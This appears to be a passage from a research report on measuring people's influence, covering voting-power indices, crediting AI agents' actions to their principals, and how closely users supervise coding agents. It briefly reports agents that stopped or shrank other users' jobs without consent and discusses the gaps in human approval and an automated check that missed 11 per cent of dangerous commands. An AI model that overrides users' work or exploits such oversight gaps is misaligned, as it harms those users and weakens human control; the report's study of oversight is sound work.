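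Separate agents don't always do worse. In the clinic, firmer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 teams to 95 per cent, above the coordinator's 84 per cent, though the coordinator didn't receive those instructions. In the computing task, adding a lead agent to direct the others helped teams of every size. But when different people's agents happen to meet on a shared platform, the agents may have no common lead or instructions. Whoever controls a coordinator can also decide whose request gives way, a risk that these scores don't measure.

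Testing one user at a time would have missed most of these failures. In the computing task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Agents built on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without those users' consent, and the runs in which this happened usually had higher total scores. Evaluators should therefore test assistants with as many simultaneous users as the assistants will have in practice, and record each user's result as well as the total.

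## Total influence and its distribution in collective decisions

Voting clearly illustrates that total influence and its distribution are separate quantities. A voting rule fixes the result for every combination of votes, so a researcher can calculate each voter's influence exactly, given an assumption about how the others vote. Some rule changes alter the total without changing any voter's share, while others change the shares but not the total.

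### Three measures of voting power

The Penrose-Banzhaf measure is the probability that a voter is pivotal when everyone else votes yes or no by tossing a fair coin. With $n$ voters, the others can vote in $2^{n-1}$ ways, so the measure for voter $i$ is

$$\psi_i=\frac{\text{combinations of the others' votes that make } i \text{ pivotal}}{2^{n-1}}$$

The British geneticist Lionel Penrose devised this measure of voting power in the 1940s, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in relative form in 1965. Penrose started from how often a voter is on the winning side. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) notes that this success rate mixes influence with luck, which Barry had distinguished.

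In 1958, Luxembourg's vote in the European Council of Ministers could never change the outcome, even though Luxembourg was on the winning side in half of all possible divisions. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, Luxembourg had one, and a proposal needed 12. The other five could only cast an even number of votes in support, so they either reached 12 without Luxembourg or fell at least two short. Penrose removed luck from the success rate by doubling the rate and subtracting 1, which gives the probability of being pivotal and is 0 for Luxembourg.

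The Shapley-Shubik index, published in 1954, puts voters in a random order, as the Network Power Index does with shareholders. A voter's index is the probability that their vote tips the result. Exactly one vote does so in each order, so the indices always sum to 1.

Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, measured how readily a voting body as a whole can act. A body's power to act is the fraction of all $2^n$ combinations of its $n$ members' votes in which a proposal passes.

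The table applies these measures to three voters under five rules.

| Rule | Each voter's chance of being pivotal | Total | Shapley-Shubik shares | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1.5 | 1/3 each | 1/2 |
| Dictator | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 |
| One voter, drawn by lot, decides | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 each | 1/2 |
| Unanimity | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.75 | 1/3 each | 1/8 |
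| Any one voter can act | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.75 | 1/3 each | 7/8 |

When three voters decide by majority rule, a voter is pivotal if the other two disagree, which happens in two of their four combinations of votes. Under unanimity, a voter is pivotal only if both of the others vote yes, which happens in one of the four, and a proposal passes in only one of the eight combinations of all three votes.

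Majority rule and the lottery both distribute influence equally, but majority rule has a higher total. A dictatorship has the same total as the lottery but a very different distribution. Unanimity has the same total and distribution as a rule that lets any one voter trigger action, which might govern a fire alarm, but a group can hardly ever act under unanimity and nearly always acts under the other rule. A full description of a voting body therefore needs the total influence, its distribution and how often the group acts.

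The total is the average number of pivotal voters, so it can exceed 1 and is not a probability. It also equals the average number of voters who get their way minus the average number who don't. If three voters each toss a coin to decide their vote, they split 3–0 a quarter of the time and 2–1 the rest, so the total under majority rule is 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5. *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gelman, 2003) explains that no other rule can have a higher total, because majority rule always sides with the larger camp.

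### What a measure that sums to 1 cannot show

If the three voters switch from majority rule to unanimity, each one's chance of being pivotal halves, but their Shapley-Shubik shares stay at one-third. Their shares also stay the same under the Banzhaf index, which divides each voter's chance of being pivotal by the sum of all the voters' chances. Such measures can show when some voters lose influence relative to others, but not when all of them lose it equally.

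Comparing Banzhaf indices over time can be misleading, as the Council of Ministers shows. By Felsenthal and Machover's figures, total influence fell from 1.31 in 1958, when the Council had six members, to 1.01 in 1995, when it had fifteen, but the indices summed to 1 throughout. When Spain and Portugal joined in 1986, Ireland's index rose from 0.041 to 0.046, even though its chance of being pivotal fell from 0.0508 to 0.0498, a smaller loss than most other members had.

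A fixed sum makes sense when voters are dividing a fixed prize. Felsenthal and Machover distinguish power as an expected share of a prize, which the Shapley-Shubik index is meant to capture, from power as influence over whether a proposal passes. When the home insurer's directors split a bonus pool, one director's gain is another's loss, but when they decide whether AI agents may set prices, the decision affects everyone and there is no prize to divide. Coleman thought most collective decisions were of this second kind.

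He also separated two powers that the Penrose-Banzhaf measure combines. A voter's power to prevent action is the fraction of passing combinations of votes that would fail if that voter switched to no. The power to initiate action is the fraction of failing combinations that would pass if the voter switched to yes. When three voters must agree unanimously, each has a power to prevent of 1 and a power to initiate of 1/7. When any one of them can act alone, each has a power to prevent of 1/7 and a power to initiate of 1.

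The United States accepted a similar trade-off when it helped to found the International Monetary Fund. It wanted important decisions to need a large majority so that it could block them. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation, objected that this would also limit the United States' power to bring about change. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices*, calculated that for decisions needing 85 per cent of the votes, the United States had complete power to prevent action but almost no power to initiate it, while the next four largest members had almost no power to do either.

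### The square-root law

As an electorate grows, each voter's influence falls but the total rises. Suppose there are $n = 2j + 1$ voters under majority rule. One voter is pivotal when the other $2j$ split evenly. The probability of an even split is the number of ways to choose which $j$ of them vote yes, divided by the number of ways they can all vote:

$$\psi=\binom{2j}{j}\frac{1}{2^{2j}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi j}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}\approx\frac{0.8}{\sqrt{n}}$$

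The first approximation uses Stirling's formula, $j!\approx\sqrt{2\pi j}\,(j/e)^j$. Multiplying by $n$ gives a total of about $0.8\sqrt{n}$.

| Voters | Each voter's chance of being pivotal | Total |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 | 0.08 | 8 |
| About 10,000 | 0.008 | 80 |
| About 1,000,000 | 0.0008 | 800 |

A dictatorship over the same million people would have a total of 1, as would a lottery that picked one of them to decide. All three systems have a power to act of 1/2. The total of 800 means that, on average, 800 more people get their way than don't. This margin is tiny in a population of a million, but no rule can achieve a larger one when voters decide by tossing coins.

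### Small coalitions

A small group can control the result of a vote even when every individual has equal influence. In a majority vote among a million people, if about 2,300 always vote yes and everyone else tosses a coin, the proposal has a 99 per cent chance of passing.

*The Influence of Variables on Boolean Functions* (Kahn, Kalai and Linial, 1988) proved that, under a broad class of yes-or-no voting rules, each side has some small coalition that could make its victory almost certain. The result covers every rule under which extra support never hurts a proposal and the proposal passes half the time if everyone votes by coin toss. According to *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012), either side can reach a 99 per cent chance of winning by bribing a fraction of the $n$ voters proportional to $1/\log n$, which shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows.

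Under every such rule, at least one voter has a chance of being pivotal of order $(\log n)/n$ or more. Bribing that voter raises the probability of victory by half their influence. The briber then repeats this with the most influential remaining voter, and a number of bribes proportional to $n/\log n$ is enough.

Some rules resist small coalitions much better than majority rule does. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) describes one, by Miklós Ajtai and Nathan Linial, under which a coalition needs on the order of $n/\log^2 n$ members even to shift the odds noticeably. A designer can therefore increase the size of the coalition needed for control but can't keep it at a fixed share of a growing electorate. An index of individual voting power doesn't measure the risk of control by a small coalition, because each of a million voters has the same score whether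 or not 2,300 of them have organised.

### Forming blocs

Voters can also gain influence by agreeing to cast all their votes for whichever side most of them support. Gelman worked out the effects for nine voters.

| Blocs | Power of each bloc member | Power of each other voter | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.273 | 0.273 | 2.46 |
| One bloc of five | 0.375 | 0 | 0.208 | 1.88 |
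| One bloc of three | 0.391 | 0.156 | 0.234 | 2.11 |
| Three blocs of three | 0.250 | – | 0.250 | 2.25 |

In a single bloc of three, a member sways the bloc when the other two disagree, which has probability 1/2. The bloc sways the result when the remaining six voters split 3–3 or 4–2 in either direction, which has probability 50/64. Multiplying the two gives each member a 0.391 probability of swaying the result, well above the 0.273 each voter has without blocs.

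The six outsiders can then raise their power from 0.156 to 0.250 by forming blocs of their own, but everyone ends up with less power than they started with. Gelman describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each group's sensible choice leaves the whole electorate worse off. Total power falls because the smaller side sometimes wins when people vote in blocs. For example, four yes voters can beat five no voters if they win two blocs by 2–1 and lose the third by 3–0.

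In a large electorate of $n$ voters, a lone bloc gives each member the greatest chance of being pivotal when it has about $1.4\sqrt{n}$ members. Among a million voters, joining a bloc of 1,400 raises a member's chance from 0.0008 to about 0.018. If everyone joined a bloc of that size, each voter's chance would be about 0.00064, and the total across all voters would be a fifth lower than with no blocs.

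These gains depend on bloc members disagreeing fairly often. A voter whose allies all vote the same way can never change the bloc's vote. Like-minded people may still win more votes by organising, but they gain success and collective ability rather than individual influence. For the same reason, the members' separate scores don't add up to the bloc's power. In the 1958 Council, the scores of France, Germany and Belgium added up to 0.8125, but a bloc of the three would have had a 0.75 chance of being pivotal.

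### Concentration in the UN Security Council

The United Nations Security Council has five permanent members, each with a veto, and ten non-permanent members. A resolution needs the support of all five permanent members and at least four of the others. Abe (2026), in *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games*, points out that a permanent member has about 100, 10 or 2.5 times the power of a non-permanent member, depending on the index used to measure power.

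| Index | Permanent member | Other member | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Shubik | 0.196 | 0.0019 | 100 |
| Penrose-Banzhaf | 0.052 | 0.0051 | 10 |
| Deegan-Packel | 0.111 | 0.044 | 2.5 |

The indices disagree because they count different events. In the Shapley-Shubik index's random order, a non-permanent member decides the result only if it comes ninth and all five permanent members have already voted, which is very rare. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure ignores order and counts each combination of votes once. The Deegan-Packel index considers only minimal winning coalitions, meaning those that would lose if any member left. Here, each consists of the five permanent members and four others, and the index divides the credit equally among the nine. A permanent member therefore gets one-ninth in every coalition, while each non-permanent member gets one-ninth in four coalitions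 out of ten.

Critics of the Council can therefore quote the ratio of 100 and its defenders the ratio of 2.5. Abe wants a single measure of concentration to settle the matter, and proposes summing the squares of the Deegan-Packel shares:

$$\mu=\sum_i DP_i^2$$

Economists measure industry concentration in the same way, using firms' market shares. The sum works for any list of shares, including one that mixes people and AI systems. In Abe's case, it also measures how much minimal winning coalitions overlap. If someone picks two of these coalitions at random, possibly the same one twice, and then one member from each, $\mu$ is the probability of picking the same member both times. The Council's $\mu$ is 0.0815, not far above the 0.0667 it would be with 15 equally powerful members.

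Abe derives the formula, up to a scale factor, from four axioms:

- Unanimity and a rule that lets any one member act are equally concentrated.
- Two members who must agree are half as concentrated as one member alone.
- Adding members who have no power changes nothing.
- A body's concentration is an average over groups of its minimal winning coalitions, with more weight on those that overlap more.

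The last axiom does the most to favour the Deegan-Packel index. Squaring the Shapley-Shubik shares instead satisfies the other three and would give the Council a score of 0.193. Squaring the Banzhaf shares would give 0.142. Abe's measure therefore doesn't settle which index to use. Felsenthal and Machover reject the Deegan-Packel index, partly because it rests on an unrealistic account of how voters bargain over a prize. The Penrose-Banzhaf ratio of 10 is easier to defend as a measure of influence over whether resolutions pass.

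Abe's score also falls when a body gets bigger, so a lower score is not always an improvement. In 2005, Brazil, Germany, India and Japan proposed a Council with 11 permanent and 14 other members. If all 11 permanent members had a veto and a resolution also needed four of the other votes, the score would drop to 0.054. The minimum for 25 members, reached when all are equal, is 0.04, so the Council would go from 22 per cent above its minimum to 35 per cent above it. Its power to act would fall from 2.6 per cent to 0.05 per cent.

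Coleman had found a milder version of this problem in the Council's growth from 11 to 15 members in the 1960s. He concluded that the Council had been almost unable to act from the start and that enlargement weakened it further. Its power to act fell from 2.8 to 2.6 per cent, though its members' total influence barely changed. These figures are calculated as if an abstention were a no vote. In practice, a permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution, so the Council is better able to act than the figures imply.

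Abe acknowledges that a concentration score is incomplete. Nine voters have the same score whether a decision needs five votes or all nine, so Abe calls for a separate measure of decisiveness. Coleman's power to act is an obvious candidate, since it is 1/2 in the first case and 1/512 in the second.

### Real voters don't toss coins

All the Penrose-Banzhaf figures above assume that people vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, stress that a power index always depends on a statistical model of how people vote, even when it looks like a pure definition. With a million independent voters, raising each voter's chance of voting yes from 50 to 51 per cent would reduce the probability that a given voter is pivotal from 0.0008 to about $10^{-90}$.

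Real elections aren't that lopsided or that predictable, because voters' choices are correlated. A recession or a scandal can shift millions of votes in the same direction. In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested the coin-toss model against American and European elections. If the model were right, the winner's percentage margin would shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so large electorates would have much closer results than small ones. In state results for US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the margin shrank only as $n^{-0.16}$. Elections to legislatures showed a similarly weak pattern.

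They then removed the national swing from the presidential data and shuffled congressional districts between states at random, which removed the regional patterns too. The exponent became −0.494, almost exactly what the square-root law predicts. This is good evidence that the law fails because of shared swings.

In the real data, the chance of casting a decisive vote falls roughly as $n^{-0.9}$, so multiplying the electorate by 100 raises total influence by a factor of about 1.6, compared with 10 under the square-root law. Total influence is also much lower than that law predicts. If forecasters expect a million voters to split evenly, with a standard error of 3 percentage points, each voter has about a 1 in 75,000 chance of being decisive, and total influence is about 13 instead of 800.

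The difference affects how countries should share votes in an international body. Penrose argued that a country of 400 million people should have ten times as many votes as one of 4 million, because he thought each person in the larger country had only a tenth as much influence over its government. Gelman and colleagues' estimate implies about 63 times as many, and they conclude that votes proportional to population are roughly fair.

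Defenders of the indices, such as Felsenthal and Machover, reply that the indices are meant to measure how much power a constitution gives each member, whatever the members want, and not to predict elections. Felsenthal and Machover think it is right to treat every combination of votes as equally likely when nothing else is known. Leech adds that this assumption reflects each member's right to vote either way. Gelman and colleagues answer that a model can treat all voters alike and still allow their votes to be correlated, which makes some combinations more likely than others. Knowing nothing about particular voters is therefore no reason to assume that they vote independently.

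A laboratory study, *Standard Voting Power Indices Work*, offers the indices some support. Participants with different numbers of votes bargained in online chat rooms. Two standard indices reflected the power participants had from their votes, while other indices and simple proportionality did not. However, the experiment was designed to reduce or eliminate political forces other than vote trading, so it can't show that the indices work where voters share loyalties and opinions.

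The results about small coalitions still hold under some changes to the assumptions. *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions* (2026) cites a 2019 proof that a small coalition can force at least one of the two results even when voters are independent but not evenly split. *Influences in Mixing Measures* (2023) extends the original theorem to some kinds of correlated votes. But a large enough shared swing can outweigh a small coalition. With the 3-point standard error above, a bloc would need about 122,000 of the million votes, not 2,300, to be 99 per cent sure of winning a majority vote.

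The coin-toss model is still useful for comparing constitutions, particularly for small committees that face varied issues. For instance, it can show how much a veto would reduce the total influence of a council's members, even before anyone knows who they will be. To find out whether a real electorate has lost influence, a researcher should instead calculate each voter's chance of being pivotal from forecasts or past results.

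Even that calculation can make voters look powerless when they largely agree. If forecasters expect 60 per cent of a million voters to choose one party, with the same 3-point standard error, the total falls from 13 to about 0.05. Yet the voters still decide who governs, and the result would change if enough of them changed their minds. A researcher can measure this collective ability by estimating how the result would change if 5, 10 or 20 per cent of voters switched sides.

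## Crediting the actions of AI agents to people

It is harder to tell whose influence a result reflects when an AI agent buys, negotiates or publishes for someone than when a person votes in an election. Suppose a woman tells an agent to sell her bicycle for at least $200, and it accepts an offer of $210 while she is asleep. She is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts, and the agent is her delegate. The sale may reflect her wishes, a setting on the marketplace that runs the agent, a default that the model's developer chose, or a tendency of the model that nobody chose.

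Researchers who credit people with everything their AI agents do will never find that delegating reduces a person's influence, while researchers who count only what people do themselves will find a reduction every time someone delegates.

### Delegation in economics and law

Delegating is difficult because a delegate usually knows things that the principal doesn't, and may want something different. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. The standard remedies are monitoring, enforcement and rewards for good results. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that these will work well on AI agents, because the agents make many decisions that people can't interpret and act at unprecedented speed and scale.

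This theory suggests measuring what delegation costs. If a loyal and perfectly informed delegate would have sold the bicycle for $260, the woman has lost $50. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) takes a similar approach to agents that bargain for firms, comparing their deals with the deals game theory predicts. But an agent that ignored her instructions might also have got $260, so a good price doesn't prove that she had influence. A completed sale doesn't prove that the agent was loyal, either. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) points out that people give a negotiating agent private information and the authority to bind them. An agent could close the deal by telling the buyer her minimum price.

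Lawyers start from the relationship between an agent and the person it acts for. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative summary of American law that Kolt quotes, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees that another will act on her behalf and under her control, and the other consents. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that software doesn't consent, so AI agents fit this definition badly. The law is still a good source of tests for deciding whose action something was.

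### Tests for attributing a delegated action

| Test | Question about the bicycle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Did she permit the agent to sell it? | One broad permission can cover choices she never considered |
| Specificity | How much did her instruction settle? | A few words may be enough for an agent that knows what she wants |
| Changed wishes | Would the result have differed if she had wanted something else? | Several people may each have been able to change the result |
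| Notice and revocation | Could she have found out and stopped the sale in time? | Being able to stop something is less than being able to choose the alternative |
| Endorsement | Would she approve of the sale on reflection? | She might approve of a sale she had no part in |

Authorisation is the easiest of these to check, but relying on it can mean crediting people with results they tried to prevent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that a principal can be liable for what a delegate does with ostensible authority, which is authority that her words or conduct led others to believe the delegate had. If she told buyers that the agent could close the sale, a sale at $150 may bind her even if she had privately told the agent not to accept less than $200. This rule protects buyers, who can't see her private instructions. Because it determines who bears the consequences, it is little help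 in working out who had influence.

The specificity of people's instructions is a poor guide to their influence because skilled people often delegate more. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent took about five actions for each instruction from a novice and about twelve for each one from an expert. Counting instructions per action would therefore credit novices with more than twice as much influence, even though 15 per cent of their sessions ended in verified success, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users with intermediate expertise or more.

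The changed-wishes test follows from the definition of influence. As in the proposed bus-shelter experiment, an evaluator could randomly tell some sellers to want a quick sale and others to want a high price, then compare how often the agent holds out for a better offer. The evaluator has to state which wishes they varied, because an agent might respond to a seller's wishes about price but always sell to a buyer that pays the marketplace a fee.

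*When LLM Agents Negotiate* cites a finding by Imas and colleagues (2025) that the results of delegated bargaining still vary substantially between principals, the people the agents bargain for. So it matters who the principal is, but some of the variation could come from people's skill at writing instructions rather than from what they want.

The notice-and-revocation test also has a legal basis. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) quotes a comment in the Restatement that a principal's right of control presupposes that the principal remains able to assess the delegate's performance, give it instructions and end the relationship. In Coleman's terms, however, someone who can only stop an agent has the power to prevent action but not to initiate it. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) describes a negotiation arrangement in which the AI proposes and the person decides. The person can reject any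 proposal but may never learn of an offer that the AI left out.

Using endorsement as the test can count luck, in Barry's sense, as influence. It can also miss real influence, because a seller who regrets an order she clearly gave still determined the result. Endorsement is most useful as a check on the changed-wishes test. If the agent talked the seller into wanting a quick sale, the outcome would follow her wishes closely, but she might object once she learned how she came to have them.

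To measure a principal's influence over an AI agent's actions, researchers should first test whether the agent would act differently if her wishes changed. They should then check whether she would notice if the agent stopped following her wishes and whether she could revoke its authority, to determine whether she could regain control.

### Degree of responsibility

Even a good test of whether someone made a difference breaks down when two causes would each have been enough. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with this by counting how many other things would have had to change before a person's action became decisive. If that number is $k$, the person's degree of responsibility is

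$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

If someone wins an election 11–0, each voter has a responsibility of 1/6, because five others would have had to switch sides before that voter's choice decided the result. In a 6–5 victory, each of the six who voted for the winner has a responsibility of 1. Someone who did not cause the outcome has a responsibility of 0.

Suppose the woman told the agent to take the first decent offer, and the marketplace also requires its agents to accept any offer above the minimum. Either her instruction or the marketplace's rule would have been enough for a sale, provided the agent followed it.

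- Her instruction has a responsibility of 1/2, because the sale depends on it only if the marketplace's rule is switched off.
- The marketplace's rule also has 1/2, for the same reason.
- The agent's carrying out the sale has 1, because there would have been no sale without it.

These figures add up to 2, so they are not shares of a whole. They also depend on which actions the researcher includes. The woman's decision to leave the bicycle on the site has a responsibility of 1, since removing it would have prevented the sale.

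Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, the responsibility a person should have expected to bear given what she believed beforehand. If she thought there was an 80 per cent chance that the marketplace had no such rule, her degree of blame is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.9. A lawyer might argue that the calculation should use the beliefs she ought to have had, which would change the figure.

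Chockler and Halpern's formula is harder to apply to supervisors. If any one of three employees could have blocked the sale and none did, each has a responsibility of 1, whether they studied the offer or never looked at it. If blocking it required two of them, each has a responsibility of 1/2. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might be a better name than "responsibility". They also note that the voter in a 1–0 election and each winning voter in a 100–99 election score 1, and mention work on a definition that uses the Shapley value to distinguish the two cases.

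### Splitting credit among several claimants

An AI agent's actions often have at least four possible sources: the user, the business that deploys the agent, the developer, and the model's own dispositions. The first three can overlap, as they do in Claude Code. In August, new sessions on several plans began using an automated check instead of asking the user to approve each action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users can switch modes, and a business's administrator can set a default for its staff or turn the automated check off. A user who never opens the settings therefore works under a rule that her employer or Anthropic chose.

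The Shapley value, which underlies the Shapley-Shubik voting index, divides a result among all its sources. It adds them in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the result when it is added:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\left[v(B\cup\{i\})-v(B)\right]$$

Here $B$ is the set of sources that come before source $i$ in a given order, and $v$ is the size of the result when only those sources are present.

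Imagine a customer who asks an agent on a price-comparison site to buy "good" home insurance. It buys a policy that costs $120 a year more than the cheapest adequate one. An evaluator reruns the purchase with all 16 combinations of four factors and finds three effects:

- Asking for "good" cover instead of "adequate" cover adds $40, whatever else is present.
- The site lists policies that pay it commission first, and the model tends to pick the first on a list. Together, the ranking and the habit add $20, but neither adds anything alone.
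- The developer's default lets the agent pay without asking for confirmation. This adds another $60 if the ranking and the habit are both present, because the customer would have noticed a large overcharge but missed a small one.

The developer's default matters only when it comes after both the ranking and the habit, which happens in a third of the orders. The developer therefore gets credit for a third of $60, or $20. The first column of figures below gives the full split, and the others show how it changes under two different assumptions.

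| Claimant | Four separate claimants | Model's habit credited to the developer | Paying without confirmation treated as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Comparison site | $30 | $40 | $40 |
| Developer | $20 | $40 | $0 |
| Model's habit | $30 | – | $40 |

Crediting the model's habit to the developer raises the site's share from $30 to $40, even though the site did nothing differently. This happens because the Shapley value divides a joint effect equally among the claimants needed for it, and there are now two instead of three. The human share of the result also rises, from 75 to 100 per cent. One way to decide whether to credit the developer is to ask whether the developer knows about the habit and could remove it. If so, the developer has influence over it, even if nobody put it there on purpose.

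The last column shows how much the result depends on what counts as normal. If agents ordinarily pay without confirmation, the developer's default makes no difference. Someone has to choose a normal setting for each factor before the calculation starts, and a developer and a consumer group would probably choose differently.

The split also describes only what happened, whereas influence is a capacity to change what happens. If the customer could have avoided the whole $120 by asking for "the cheapest adequate policy", she had more influence over the price than her $40 share reflects. An evaluator should report the changed-wishes result for each claimant alongside the split.

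### How closely people supervise agents

Most of the evidence on whether people notice what their AI agents do comes from coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approved all actions automatically | About 20% for newer users, over 40% for those with 750 sessions |
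| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones |
| Length of the median turn | About 45 seconds |
| Length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded | Under 25 minutes in October 2025, over 45 minutes in January 2026 |

Anthropic sees the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users stop checking every step but keep monitoring the agent. That is plausible, but a user who lets the agent run longer also has more time in each turn to interrupt it. In about a third of interruptions, the user supplied missing context or corrections, and in 17 per cent, the user interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

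Claude also stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Asking can protect users' influence if the agent does it at the right moments. It also means the model's dispositions partly determine which decisions reach the user.

Anthropic's later study of expertise used a model to list the decisions in each session, and credited users with about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. These percentages count every listed decision equally, so the user's 20 per cent could include the decision that mattered most.

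People seem to pay much more attention to plans than to single actions. In its August 2026 post on auto mode, Anthropic reported that users rejected 39 per cent of Claude's plans but approved 97 per cent of its requests to act. A high approval rate is reasonable if nearly all the requests are safe, so the company had a research vendor replace one request with an obviously dangerous command in sessions with 1,053 paid testers. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Real users may refuse more often, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose.

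Surveys also suggest that people inspect results more carefully than actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. An agent can delete data or read a password without leaving a trace in the code. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 70.1 per cent of survey respondents said they paid more attention when the work was important or risky. But in Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who knew about security incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't.

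Approval records also leave out supervision that happens before an agent asks for approval. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers begin overseeing agents when they configure them and plan the work. Someone who denies an agent access to a database has more control over the agent than someone who approves each of its queries without reading them.

In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, agrees that it is better than constant requests for approval but notes that it would still have missed 11 per cent. Better protection can increase users' influence by preventing results they don't want, but it also gives the developer more say over what counts as dangerous. For example, users can add their own prohibitions, but auto mode sets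 aside any permission broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.

Automated checks also make interruption rates harder to compare. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that its automatic review interrupts the user at least once in about 7 per cent of the chats that use it. Anthropic's rate measures how often users interrupt the agent. A low rate in Cursor's data could mean that the agent rarely attempts anything risky, but in Anthropic's it could mean that nobody is watching the agent.

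### Governing society and completing a task

In November 2026, a public dispute broke out over which decisions people should hand to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that, according to her sources, many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. She cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, including one about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had both recently spoken in favour of people keeping control.

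Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and he distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing over governance "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. He also thought it might be necessary to limit how autonomously AI builds the next AI systems. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Axios stood by its report, and suggests that the executives may disagree less than their rhetoric implies, since Altman had also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea".

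Some critics doubt that the distinction settles much. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argues that developing AI to replace human workers is undemocratic because nobody voted for it. On this view, people can lose a say in society's direction even if AI only completes tasks. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports a wider concern. Ball thinks the industry has largely accepted growing AI control of companies and governing bodies because people think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

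Amodei's distinction is useful for measurement because a person can delegate a task and keep her influence, as Abizadeh's godfather does. It is harder to apply when an agent repeats a task for many people. Settling one storm claim is a task, but if the home insurer's agents settle every claim and nobody has decided what counts as storm damage, the pattern of the agents' decisions becomes the rule for half the market.

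An evaluator can look for questions that a task leaves open and that the affected people disagree about. If no person has settled such a question or could reopen it, the agent is governing those people on that question, even if each decision is minor. If, for example, an insurer's board wrote the rule its agents apply and can change it, the agents are carrying out a task, though the customers may have no more say than before.

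### Chains of agents

Agents can also instruct other agents, and a person's wishes may not reach the last one. Suppose each agent passes on the bicycle seller's instruction with probability $q$, and otherwise replaces it with a default that doesn't depend on what she wants. Her instruction gets through a chain of $n$ agents with probability $q^n$, and a change in her wishes shifts the probability of the result by the same amount.

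| Chance that each agent passes on the instruction | 1 agent | 5 agents | 10 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 80% | 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

With ten agents that are each 95 per cent reliable, the other 40 per cent of the influence belongs to the agents' defaults. Defaults near the end of the chain have more influence because fewer later agents can replace them. The tenth agent's default determines the result 5 per cent of the time, and the first agent's about 3 per cent.

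These figures assume that the agents fail independently. If they all run on the same model and misread the same instructions, any instruction the first agent reads correctly, the others will too. The seller would then keep 95 per cent of her influence however long the chain was. Real chains probably fall between these two cases.

Checking with the seller before the final step can restore much of her lost influence. If she corrects four-fifths of the lost instructions, her influence in the ten-agent chain rises from 60 to 92 per cent. If she corrects only 13.6 per cent, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command, her influence rises to 65 per cent.

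Other ways of assigning credit don't decay like this. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a verifiable chain of authority for AI agents. Such a record could show that the tenth agent acted with permission, but not whether it was still pursuing what the seller wanted. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives the seller and every agent a responsibility of 1 if the sale depended on her instruction and on each agent passing it on, however many agents there are.

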